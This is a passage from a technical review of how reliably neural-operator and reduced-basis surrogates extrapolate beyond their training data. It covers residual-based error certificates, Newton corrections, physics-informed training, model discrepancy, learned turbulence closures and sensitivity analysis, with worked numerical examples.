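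The remaining problem outside the training range was extrapolation rather than the thin cells. For a smaller version of the operator, about two thirds of the energy of the error in the potential lay more than 1 cm from the electrode's corners, compared with a fifth inside the range. The reduced-basis surrogate did much better on the same eight tests, probably because it can only combine patterns from real solutions.

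Dovelos trained each version once, and developed the versions with more data and a larger network after seeing how an earlier version performed on the same 20 tests. The results inside the training range may therefore be slightly optimistic.

### The cost of certification

The redesigned operator takes 0.27 seconds to make a prediction, and the check takes about 1.1 seconds. FEniCSx, a widely used package for solving such equations, solves the problem on the same triangles in 0.7 seconds, and its solution needs the same check. A certified prediction therefore takes about 1.4 seconds and a certified conventional solution about 1.8, but the prediction's interval is 200,000 to 300,000 times as wide, even inside the training range.

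A user could certify the surrogate's prediction first and run the conventional solver only if the interval is too wide. At these speeds, this saves time only if fewer than about a quarter of the predictions fail the check. With a 1% target, the operator's predictions failed in all eight tests outside the training range, so the user would have had to run both methods each time.

A few steps of a conventional iterative solver can improve the operator's prediction. Starting from the prediction on the original grid, five steps gave intervals 0.12% to 0.31% wide inside the training range, but every interval outside it was still wider than 1%. A better iterative method reached a width of 0.0014% in three steps starting from zero, without using the prediction. Starting from the operator's prediction instead saved one step, or 0.18 seconds.

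A reduced-basis prediction takes about a millisecond, so the check takes up nearly all of the computing time. The check is still far faster than the 28 days that Eiras and colleagues needed to bound a network's residual over a whole region, because it covers only one prediction. Dovelos expects certified surrogates to save substantial time only on larger problems, where a conventional solution takes long to compute and the time for the check grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

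Conventional solvers can also be wrong. Engineers often test them by repeating a calculation on finer grids and checking that the answer converges, but this may not reveal an error. Dovelos put five plausible one-line mistakes into a correct solver, and all five versions passed this test. One of them had a wrong boundary condition and gave an impedance only 0.2% from the true value. The certificate detected the error in all five. It also detected that a program, written by a language model, never solved the equation, although its answers converged on finer grids.

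All these results come from one linear, steady problem, with 14 tests of reduced-basis surrogates and 8 of each neural operator outside the training range. This form of the Prager–Synge bound relies on the equation being linear and steady. Dovelos notes that similar certificates exist for tissue whose conductivity rises with the field, but did not test them in this study.

### Correcting a prediction with its residual

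For nonlinear equations, the residual can also help to correct a prediction. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, use it to teach a neural operator about its own errors. Write the equation as $R(u) = 0$, and let $\hat u$ be the prediction and $e = u - \hat u$ its error. The estimated error $e_{\text{est}}$ is the solution of

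$$R'(\hat u)\, e_{\text{est}} = -R(\hat u),$$

where $R'$ is the derivative of $R$. This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces a curved function with its tangent. Solving this linear equation usually takes much less time than solving the original one.

An example with a single number in place of the whole field shows how the correction behaves. The equation $u + u^3 = 10$ has the solution $u = 2$, and the derivative of its left side is $1 + 3u^2$. If the prediction is 1.8, the residual is −2.368, the derivative is 10.72 and the correction is $2.368/10.72 = 0.221$. The corrected value is 2.021.

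| Prediction | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Reducing the original error from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the remaining error about 100 times smaller, because the remaining error is second order, meaning that it shrinks with the square of the original. To see why, expand the equation around the prediction:

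$$0 = R(\hat u + e) = R(\hat u) + R'(\hat u)\,e + \text{remainder}.$$

If $R'$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, the remainder is at most $\tfrac12 L|e|^2$ in size. The correction ignores the remainder. Combining the two equations gives $R'(\hat u)(e_{\text{est}} - e) = \text{remainder}$, so

$$|e_{\text{est}} - e| \le \tfrac12\,\gamma L\,|e|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the inverse of $R'(\hat u)$ and so acts as a stability constant. In the last row of the table, the prediction is so far from the solution that the correction more than doubles the error. A bad extrapolation can have the same problem. Singh and colleagues accordingly describe their theorem as local and require the prediction to start close enough to the solution.

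Their operator also uses a learned prediction of the correction for each new input instead of solving the correction equation. The researchers first train a preliminary operator on half of the simulations, then calculate corrections at further inputs from the training distribution. They train a Gaussian process to predict these corrections and their uncertainty, and hold it fixed while they train the final Bayesian operator on the other half of the simulations. The error formula no longer limits the predicted correction outside the training distribution. The researchers say the theorem does not guarantee that the final uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

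Inside the training distribution, the method reduced the mean error on a nonlinear diffusion equation from 10.5% to 1.0% for one operator design and from 7.7% to 0.75% for a second, using half as many full simulations as an ordinary Bayesian operator. The average coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 84% to 95% for the first design and from 86% to 94% for the second. The errors of the ordinary operators levelled off at roughly 9.5% and 6.5%, even with about 8,000 simulations.

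Two further tests went beyond the training conditions, though neither measured coverage there. In one, researchers trained operators to predict heat flow and stress in an insulating pad between steel beams, using only random variations on a uniform mix of materials. They then used the operators to search for a good design, which led to very uneven mixes, and checked the results with conventional simulations. By the study's measure, the ordinary operator's design leaked 21% more heat than the one found with the conventional solver, and it exceeded the limit. The residual-informed operator's design leaked 3% more and stayed within the limit.

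The other test used brain scans. The operators predict a tumour's final shape from maps of how easily its cells spread and how fast they multiply. Every training simulation started the tumour in the same place, but the patients' tumours were elsewhere. The researchers searched for the maps that best reproduced each patient's tumour, then measured the overlap between the predicted and actual tumours on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four patients, the average overlap was 0.91 with the residual-informed operator, 0.73 with the ordinary operator and 0.94 with the conventional solver.

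A high overlap could mean that the maps had compensated for the wrong starting point. To check this, the researchers took one more patient and ran the conventional solver from a starting point inside that patient's own tumour, using the maps produced by the residual-informed operator. The overlap was 0.92, which suggests that the maps were reasonable. This is evidence that the correction is accurate under a moderate shift, but not that its uncertainty estimate is reliable.

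### Physics-informed training as an aid to extrapolation

Training a network to satisfy an equation does not give a bound, but it might make extrapolation more accurate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this for fusion reactors in *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation*. The Grad-Shafranov equation describes how magnetic forces balance the pressure of a hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Their neural operator predicts a map of the magnetic flux from four numbers that describe the plasma's shape.

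The researchers trained the same network in three ways on 6,000 shapes. The data-only scheme used complete solutions from a conventional solver. The physics-only scheme used no solutions and penalised violations of the equation, the boundary condition and a target for the total current. The combined scheme used the physics penalties and the true values at 100 of about 16,000 grid points per shape. They then tested the networks on 2,000 shapes from wider ranges. For example, the plasma's main radius ranged from 1 to 1.5 in training and from 0.5 to 2 in testing. The table gives the mean and spread of the error across shapes.

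| Training | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Growth in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.26% ± 0.05% | 10.17% ± 14.36% | about 39 times |
| Physics only | 0.68% ± 0.21% | 10.37% ± 12.28% | about 15 times |
| Combined | 0.48% ± 0.07% | 4.76% ± 4.77% | about 10 times |

Physics penalties alone did not reduce the average error outside the training range. The error grew by a smaller factor than with data alone, but only because it was already higher inside the range. Combining the penalties with a few true values roughly halved the error outside the range. Ding and colleagues say that the physics constraints bound the error, but this is a test result, not a proven limit. Even with combined training, the spread of the errors was as large as their mean, so some shapes had much larger errors than others.

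The training penalties also apply only to the training inputs, so a network can satisfy the equation closely for those 6,000 shapes and violate it for a new one.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026) also trained a network without using any solutions as training data. It predicts the concentration of a chemical as it flows between two electrodes, for different values of five operating conditions. Across 1,000 random combinations of these conditions inside the training range, its mean error was 1.0%, and it ran about five times as fast as a conventional solver.

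To test extrapolation, they raised one condition at a time above its training maximum and kept the others in range. They describe the network as robust in these tests, but found the overpotential, the extra voltage that drives the reaction, the hardest condition to handle. The reaction rate depends exponentially on the overpotential, so at 300 kelvin, raising it from the training maximum of 0.30 volts to 0.33 volts makes the reaction about 1.8 times as fast at the same concentration. A step of 10% of the training range can therefore be a small extrapolation for one input and a large one for another. The tests also don't cover cases where several conditions are out of range at once.

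Physics-informed training can fail even inside the training range. When Ding and colleagues gave the equation's residual too much weight relative to the other penalties, training on a single plasma shape produced a solution far from the true one. A weight of 0.00001 gave the best result. In two simpler network designs, estimating the equation's derivatives from differences between neighbouring grid points, instead of differentiating the network exactly, reduced the error by about two thirds. Fernández-García and colleagues also chose their weights by trial. They gave the conditions at the electrodes a weight of $10^{12}$ and the transport equation a weight of $10^3$, although such numbers partly reflect the units of each term.

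### Misleading residuals

Without an error bound, the average residual can be an unreliable guide to the error. Among the networks Ding and colleagues trained on data alone, a convolutional one had an error of 0.36% and an average residual of 31, while a basic network had an error of 4.93% and an average residual of 5. A user who chose the one with the smaller residual would have got almost 14 times the error.

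The researchers used a plain average over grid points instead of the dual norm, so small ripples in an accurate prediction could produce a large residual, as in the heated rod example.

The amount of data had a similar effect. When the number of true values per shape rose from 10 to 1,000 in the combined scheme, the error fell from 0.75% to 0.42%, but the measure of the squared residual more than doubled. All these comparisons come from inside the training range, where a user would have the best chance of calibrating the residual against known errors.

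Other quantities that a user can calculate without the true solution may work better, if they take the new input into account. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, Dong and Cheng (2026) study the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the steady temperature that a pattern of heat sources produces. They split the sources into waves of different frequencies. The exact solution divides the strength $f_i$ of each wave by a known number $\lambda_i$, which is larger for higher frequencies. Their learned operator multiplies it by $h(\lambda_i)$ instead, so its squared energy error is exactly

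$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(1/\lambda_i - h(\lambda_i)\big)^2\, |f_i|^2.$$

Training constrains $h$ only at the frequencies in the training data. In one experiment, Dong and Cheng trained an operator on frequencies up to 12, then added frequencies up to 28 to the test inputs. A score based on the operator's accuracy at familiar frequencies correlated with the actual error at only 0.31, compared with 0.98 when the test inputs contained no new frequencies. The strength of the new frequencies in each input correlated with the error at 0.94.

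They also report a perfect correlation for a score that weights the operator's error at each frequency by the strength of that frequency in the input. The test inputs contained only familiar frequencies, for which the score is the formula above, so the correlation is perfect by definition. Calculating the formula requires knowing every $\lambda_i$, and anyone who knows them could divide by them to get the exact solution. The strength of unfamiliar frequencies is a more practical warning sign because it needs only the input, but it indicates which predictions are likely to be worst, not how large their errors could be.

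## What if the governing equations are wrong or incomplete?

An error bound calculated from a residual limits the distance between a prediction and the solution of the stated equation. If the equation leaves out something important, a prediction can have an error bound of zero and still be wrong about the real system. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, a purely mathematical check of whether a computer solved the stated model correctly, from validation, which needs measurements of the real system to check whether the model describes it well enough for its purpose.

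Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, consider a ball that starts 8 metres above the ground, moving downwards at 1 metre per second. A model without air resistance uses the equation $x'' = -10$, where $x$ is the height in metres and 10 is the acceleration due to gravity. The prediction $x(t) = 8 - t - 5t^2$ matches the initial height and velocity and satisfies this equation exactly, so its residual and error bound are both zero. After one second, it puts the ball at 2 metres, but with air resistance the ball is at 3.5 metres.

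After a tenth of a second, when the ball is moving too slowly for air resistance to matter much, the same prediction is accurate to 2 millimetres. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that only a particular prediction can be called valid, not a model in general. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but engineers rely on it wherever its errors do not affect the result.

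### Model discrepancy

Scientists often adjust a model's unknown parameters until its output fits the measurements, then use the fitted model as if it were exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for the model's own error:

$$z_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement at input $x_i$, $f$ is the physical model with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The function $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model with its best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and estimated it together with $\theta$.

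Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied what happens with and without this term, using a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. Without friction, the machine would follow the linear law $y = \beta x$ with $\beta = 0.65$. Because it loses efficiency to friction, its true output is

$$y = \frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x}.$$

At an effort of 4, for example, the machine produces 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6. The parameter $\beta$ still has a physical meaning, as the machine's efficiency at very low effort.

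*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the results of fitting the linear law without a discrepancy term. The table shows the estimate of $\beta$ and its standard deviation.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

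More data make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. When the data cover efforts up to 4, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and almost 7 with 91. The same happens to predictions beyond the data. At an effort of 6, where the true output is 3.00, the line predicts 3.37 ± 0.17 with 11 observations and 3.43 ± 0.07 with 91, so the error grows from 2 standard deviations to 6.

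O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model has the wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 measurements taken before time 1, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, but the object peaks at 12.2, at time 2.2. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), ignoring the discrepancy between model and reality likewise gives biased and overconfident estimates of two physical parameters.

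Measurements can reveal a discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between the measurements and the fitted model follow a smooth pattern. For the machine with efforts up to 4, the true output is slightly above the best-fitting line at efforts below 3 and falls below the line at higher efforts. But noise can hide such a pattern, and O'Hagan notes that even in this simple example it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

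### Why a flexible correction does not fix extrapolation

Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ solves the problem within the observed range. At an effort of 1.5, O'Hagan's predictions were good and improved with more data. The estimate of $\beta$, which had been wrong with too little uncertainty, became much less certain but still missed the true value. Li and Xiong report average estimates of 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61.

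Data alone do not determine how much of the output to attribute to the physical law and how much to the correction. For any slope $\beta$, adding the correction $\delta(x) = y(x) - \beta x$ to the law's prediction $\beta x$ gives the true output exactly. At an effort of 4, the correction is −0.43 with a slope of 0.65 and −0.03 with a slope of 0.55. Both combinations would fit perfectly even with unlimited data up to an effort of 4.

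Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its prior mean of zero, so the prediction comes from the linear law alone. At an effort of 20, the law predicts 13 with a slope of 0.65 and 11 with a slope of 0.55, while the machine produces 6.5. The correction widens the intervals, but O'Hagan warns that they may still be too narrow.

Knowledge about friction can help separate $\beta$ from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at no effort, and decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. In Li and Xiong's comparison, these constraints raised the estimate of $\beta$ to about 0.64.

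Li and Xiong propose a less detailed assumption, which fixes the average discrepancy over a chosen range. Setting the average to zero gives an estimate of 0.629 if the range is efforts from 0.2 to 1, and 0.574 if it is efforts from 0.2 to 4. They also find a value of the average that gives exactly 0.65, but calculating it requires the true curve.

Extrapolation can be unreliable even with the correct parameter. At an effort of 6, the linear law predicts 3.9 with the true slope and 3.4 with the best-fitting one, so the true slope gives the larger error. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

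Weaker knowledge can still give a range. Suppose an engineer knows that the output at an effort of 4 is 2.17, and that more effort never reduces output or improves efficiency. The output at 6 must lie between 2.17 and $2.17 \times 6/4 = 3.25$, which includes the true value of 3.00. At an effort of 20, the range is 2.17 to 10.8, which also includes the true value but is much less informative.

### Reliable laws with an uncertain component inside

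Oliver and colleagues also point out that engineers often measure one quantity but need to predict another, and that a correction added to the model's output and fitted to the first quantity cannot be applied to the second. They therefore put the correction inside the model, where the error arises.

Their approach applies to models that combine highly reliable laws, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable components, such as a formula for how a material responds to force. In symbols,

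$$\mathcal{R}(u, \tau) = 0, \qquad \tau = \tau_m(u; \theta) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ expresses the reliable laws, $u$ is the state of the system, and $\tau$ is a quantity that those laws leave open. The formula $\tau_m$ is the uncertain component, and $\varepsilon$ represents its error. Measured and predicted quantities both depend on the same $\tau$, so measurements of one provide information about the other.

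This structure allows a model to extrapolate while its uncertain component stays within the range where it was tested. Suppose engineers have stretched steel samples by up to 0.1% in a laboratory and want to predict how a building taller than any existing one will bend. The balance of forces holds at any height, and the formula for the steel depends on local conditions such as temperature and how far the steel is stretched. After solving the equations, the engineers can check how much the steel stretches at every point. If the stretch never exceeds 0.08%, the prediction extrapolates in height but uses the steel formula only within the tested range. If it reaches 0.3% somewhere, the prediction also extrapolates the formula there.

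The simple machine's correction offers no such separation, because it depends on the effort, the very quantity that goes beyond the data.

According to Oliver and colleagues, an extrapolation of this kind is credible only if:

- the reliable laws are not in doubt under the new conditions;
- the model, including its stated uncertainty, is consistent with all the available measurements;
- each uncertain component stays within the conditions where it has proved reliable;
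- the measurements have tested every aspect of the components that strongly affects the prediction, or independent knowledge supports it.

One example of the approach uses a simulated mass on a spring, slowed by a damper. Newton's second law is treated as reliable, but the linear formulas for the spring and damper forces are uncertain. The simulated measurements give the positions of masses of 1 and 2 units over time, and the task is to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 units.

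A fit that treated both formulas as exact gave precise parameter estimates and small errors. But under the model and its stated noise, several measurements had only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The researchers rejected the model for extrapolation because they could not tell how large its errors would be for a mass of 5. They also ruled out extrapolation when an engineer knows that the damper formula is wrong but not why.

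They then supposed that someone had noticed the damper getting warm, which would change the fluid's viscosity and therefore the damping. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the damper should warm less and its damping should vary less. If so, a range of damping wide enough for a light mass should be more than wide enough for a heavy one.

The measurements supported this explanation. The standard deviation of the damping needed to fit them fell from about 0.041 for a mass of 1 to 0.023 for a mass of 2. A model calibrated on the lightest mass was consistent with all the measurements, and the true top speed for a mass of 5 fell within the model's plausible range.

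This is a favourable test, because the researchers built the simulated system with exactly the temperature effect their engineer suspected. With only two masses to compare, a wrong explanation might also have passed. The researchers acknowledge that their process cannot detect an unsuspected phenomenon that affects the prediction but not the measurements.

### A learned turbulence closure

A learned predictor can also be the uncertain part of a physical model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe turbulent flow, but solving them in full detail is too slow for most engineering. Averaging them over time reduces the computation by about ten orders of magnitude. The averaged equations still conserve mass and momentum, but they contain an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which represents the effect of turbulent fluctuations on the average flow. A formula for this term is called a turbulence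 closure.

*Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) builds a neural network into an existing closure. The closure consists of an algebraic equation for the stress, derived from physics under a simplifying assumption, and two equations for the strength and timescale of the turbulence. Together, these equations contain seven empirical coefficients, which the network adjusts at each point based on local properties such as how fast the fluid stretches and rotates. The network's inputs in a new geometry can therefore still be similar to those in its training data.

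The researchers trained the network on flow through two square ducts, and used other ducts to choose its size and decide when to stop training. They tested it on ducts outside the training set, with Reynolds numbers (a measure of how strongly inertia dominates viscosity) up to 2.3 times the highest in training. They also applied it without retraining to flow over a series of hills, where the fluid separates from the surface and later reattaches, which does not happen in the ducts. The table compares the network's error with those of other closures and of DeepONet, a neural operator that predicts the flow without solving the equations. This error is the squared velocity error, normalised and multiplied by 1,000, so a fourfold reduction means the velocity error is about half as large.

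| Method | Error on test ducts | Error on hills |
|---|---|---|
| Standard closure | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Network adjusts coefficients | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Network adds a force | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepONet | 7.9 | 114.7 |

The most informative comparison is with the closure that adds a force. It has the same network design and training method as the more successful closure, and its output also goes into the averaged momentum equation. It improved on the standard closure in the ducts, but its error on the hills was more than eight times the standard closure's. Combining a learned component with reliable laws is therefore not enough to ensure accuracy. The more successful closure also has an algebraic equation that restricts how the network's output can affect the stress.

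The training method also mattered. Many researchers train closures on the exact average flow from detailed simulations, without running the averaged equations. In use, the closure instead receives the approximate flow that the solver produces with the closure's own output, so its inputs can leave the training range even for a flow in the training set. When Dehtyriov and colleagues trained the coefficient-adjusting network on the exact average flow, the solver failed to reach a solution on the ducts. They avoided the problem by running the solver during training. The equations can also amplify a closure's errors. Dehtyriov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 0.5% change in the stresses can change the velocities by around 10%.

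The successful duct-trained closure still failed on the shortest of the five hills, where its error was 3.0, compared with 1.7 for the standard closure. A version trained on a hill twice as long had an error of 3.1 there. Dehtyriov and colleagues describe the shortest hill as the one furthest from that training hill, but this cannot explain why the duct-trained closure did about as badly. Part of the cause could be the assumption behind the algebraic equation, which they acknowledge breaks down under strong curvature or rapid acceleration of the flow. A residual would not reveal the failure, because the solver satisfies the averaged equations with either closure.

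To apply the conditions of Oliver and colleagues, an engineer would need to check that the network's local inputs in a new flow lie within the range of its training data. The closure would also need a term for its own error. Dehtyriov and colleagues mention that Agrawal and Koutsourelakis (2024) trained a closure together with a random discrepancy term of this kind.

The evidence comes from two standard test flows on two-dimensional grids and does not cover jets, aircraft wings or compressible flow. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for learned closures, with four hill shapes, three ducts and a wall-mounted hump. Entrants may not train on the test cases but may train on similar flows, including other hill shapes. In March 2026, the best of three entries had an average velocity error of about 6% of the mean speed, and the worst about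 8%.

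## What can sensitivity analysis show about an extrapolated prediction?

Oliver and colleagues accept an extrapolation only if measurements have tested every uncertain part of the model that strongly affects the prediction. Sensitivity analysis can identify those parts by measuring how much the prediction changes when its inputs, parameters or assumptions change.

### Derivatives with respect to the inputs

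The simplest method uses derivatives. Suppose the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ of a predictor $f$ have small, independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$. The variance that these errors cause in the prediction is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 \sigma_i^2.$$

For example, suppose a predicted temperature changes by 3 degrees per unit of the first input and by 0.5 degrees per unit of the second, and the inputs have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The inputs contribute 0.09 and 0.25 to the variance of the prediction, so its standard deviation is 0.58 degrees. The second input contributes more, despite its smaller derivative, because the user knows it less precisely.

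Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can also compute the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs in a single backward pass. But these derivatives describe only the effect of small input changes. For example, the slope of $x^3$ at zero is zero, yet moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 8.

### Weighting a residual by its effect on one output

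When a governing equation is available, users can also apply an adjoint method, which weights each part of a prediction's residual by its effect on one chosen output. A stability constant instead bounds the error that a residual of a given size could cause.

Suppose the equation is a linear system $Au = b$, the prediction is $\hat u$, and the output of interest is a weighted sum $c^\top u$. The residual is $r = b - A\hat u$, so $A(u - \hat u) = r$, and the error in the output is

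$$c^\top(u - \hat u) = z^\top r, \qquad \text{where } A^\top z = c.$$

The entries of $z$ are the weights. Finding them takes one extra linear solve per output, however many equations the system has.

For example, let $A$ have diagonal entries 1 and 0.01 and zeros elsewhere, and let the residual be 0.01 in both equations. If the output is the sum of the two unknowns, the weights are 1 and 100. The output error is $1 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.01 = 1.01$, nearly all from the second equation. If the output is the first unknown, the weights are 1 and 0 and the error is only 0.01. The stability constant is 100 here, and the bound it gives on the error in that unknown is 1.4.

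For a nonlinear equation, users replace $A$ with the equation's derivative at the prediction. If the output is linear, the resulting estimate equals the change in output produced by the one-step correction of Singh and colleagues, so it ignores the same remainder, which grows with the square of the error.

Liang and Liu (2026), in *Shared Physics Responses Recover Hidden Rankings in Neural Operator Libraries*, used a correction of this kind to choose between surrogates without knowing the true solution. If $t$ is the true output and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two predictions of it, the difference between their squared errors is

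$$\lVert t - y_j\rVert^2 - \lVert t - y_i\rVert^2 = \lVert y_j\rVert^2 - \lVert y_i\rVert^2 + 2\langle t,\, y_i - y_j\rangle.$$

The truth $t$ appears only in the last term. An estimate of $t$ can therefore be far off and still rank the predictions correctly, as long as its error is nearly perpendicular to the difference between them. The method combines all the predictions into one starting point, corrects it with a single linearised solve, and ranks the predictions by their distance from the corrected point.

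Liang and Liu tested this method on eight groups of neural operators for two equations, with controlled shifts in the inputs. It ranked 99.6% of pairs correctly, while ranking by the size of the raw residual was correct for 67.8%. It chose the best prediction, or one practically as good, in 99.0% of cases, while the raw residual did so in 42.7%. In a small test on compressible flow, the equation used for the correction did not exactly match the data. The method still ranked all ten pairs correctly, but the corrected solution was more accurate than the best surrogate in only four of ten cases. Even when the ranking is correct, the best prediction may not be accurate enough to use.

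### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Variance-based methods cover a whole range of inputs instead of a single point. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs that cause it. If the inputs are independent, the first-order Sobol index of input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the average output changes with $X_i$ while the other inputs vary freely. For $Y = X_1 + 2X_2$ with independent inputs of variance 1, the two inputs contribute variances of 1 and 4, so their indices are 0.2 and 0.8.

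First-order indices miss effects that depend on several inputs at once. If $Y = X_1X_2$ and both inputs average zero, knowing one input does not change the expected output, so both indices are zero. The total index includes such interactions:

$$S_i^T = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. In this example it is 1 for both inputs.

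The indices depend on how widely each input varies. In $Y = X_1 + 2X_2$, if the standard deviation of $X_2$ is a tenth of that of $X_1$, the index of $X_2$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.04. A surrogate trained on such data can give $X_2$ far too little weight and still be accurate on held-out examples. Suppose it learns a coefficient of 0.1 for $X_2$ instead of 2. An engineer who then uses it for inputs of equal variance will calculate an index of 0.01 for $X_2$ and may wrongly conclude that $X_2$ is not worth measuring.

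### Changing the parameters that the data leave free

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, vary the fitted parameters instead of the inputs. If a change in the parameters barely affects the fit to the training data but changes a prediction, the data do not determine that prediction.

Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which the loss rises steeply, and those with eigenvalues near zero are directions in which it stays almost flat. If the columns of $U$ are the flat directions and $\hat y(x, \theta)$ is the prediction with parameters $\theta$, the score at input $x$ is

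$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \big\lVert U^\top \nabla_\theta\, \hat y(x, \theta) \big\rVert.$$

To first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the parameters vary randomly in the flat directions. The method needs only one trained network instead of the several needed for an ordinary ensemble.

For example, suppose the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The loss does not depend on $w_2$, so the flat direction is along $w_2$, and the score equals the absolute value of $x_2$. The score is 2 at (3, 2) and zero at (1000, 0). It is zero there no matter how far the point is from the data, because the data determine $w_1$ and the model assumes a straight line.

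The method therefore cannot detect an error that comes from the form of the model. For a straight line fitted to $x^3$ between −2 and 2, the data determine both the slope and the intercept, so there are no flat directions. The score is zero everywhere, including at $x = 5$, where the line's error is 113.

Madras and colleagues found that the score's correlation with the disagreement among 20 separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87 across four small datasets. They also made some input features exact combinations of others in the training data, then broke this relation in some test cases. The score identified those cases better than distance to the nearest training example.

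Results were weaker on photographs of faces. The researchers trained classifiers on images in which two attributes always occurred together, such as being male and wearing glasses. The classifiers were wrong on at least 90% of test images that had only one of the two attributes. The researchers then measured the probability that a random image of this kind would score higher than a random familiar one, which would be 0.5 by chance. With one version of the score, the probabilities were 0.77 and 0.68 when the classifier predicted sex, but 0.45 and 0.46 when it predicted attractiveness. With a second version, they were 0.36 and 0.54 for sex, and 0.52 and 0.58 for attractiveness.

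One possible reason is that a classifier that relies on glasses may keep relying on them after any small change to its parameters, while one trained from a different starting point might use the face. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully replace ordinary ensembles, which can include classifiers whose parameters are far apart.

### The sensitivities are extrapolated too

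The main objection to sensitivity analysis of a surrogate is that its sensitivities are extrapolated along with its predictions. The earlier function equals $x^3$ on the data between −2 and 2, and $x^3 + 100(|x| - 2)^2$ outside that range. Its slope at $x = 3$ is 227, while the slope of $x^3$ there is 27. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot show which slope is right.

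Suppose a ReLU network fitted to $x^3$ extrapolates with a slope of 12, and its input at $x = 5$ has an error with standard deviation 0.1. The derivative formula gives an output standard deviation of 1.2, but the true slope of 75 would give 7.5. For a tanh network that has levelled off, the formula gives zero, so the prediction looks perfectly robust even though it is wrong by more than 100.

A weather model can show the same false robustness. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) tested FourCastNetv2, a learned global weather model, by adding random noise to its starting conditions. The forecast kept its structure even with a lot of noise, and the model still produced coherent weather when it started from completely random conditions. A stable, realistic-looking forecast is therefore not evidence that the input was meaningful or that the forecast is accurate.

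One response is to take some of the sensitivity from physics. In *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis* (2026, first published in 2021), Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan studied how the temperature and speed of a 3D printer's nozzle affect the porosity of the printed part. They had only 39 experiments, so they first trained networks on 1,310 runs of a physical simulation, then updated them with the experiments. With five experiments, this pre-training cut the network's typical porosity error from 0.027 to 0.014. With 30 experiments, the error was 0.013 with or without pre-training.

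They also included the surrogate's uncertainty in the Sobol indices by drawing 100 plausible functions from a Gaussian process and calculating the indices for each, which gives a range for each index. The first-order indices were about 0.65 for speed and 0.25 for temperature. They note that the ranges reflect only the variance of the surrogate's predictions, not any bias. If an input has no effect in any of the 100 functions, its index will be zero in all of them, even if the input affects the real system.

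The simulations and experiments covered the same temperatures and speeds, so the study does not test extrapolation. A simulation can supply sensitivities for conditions where nobody has run experiments, but the sensitivities will be wrong if the simulation omits physics that matters there.

### Comparing a learned weather model with a physical one

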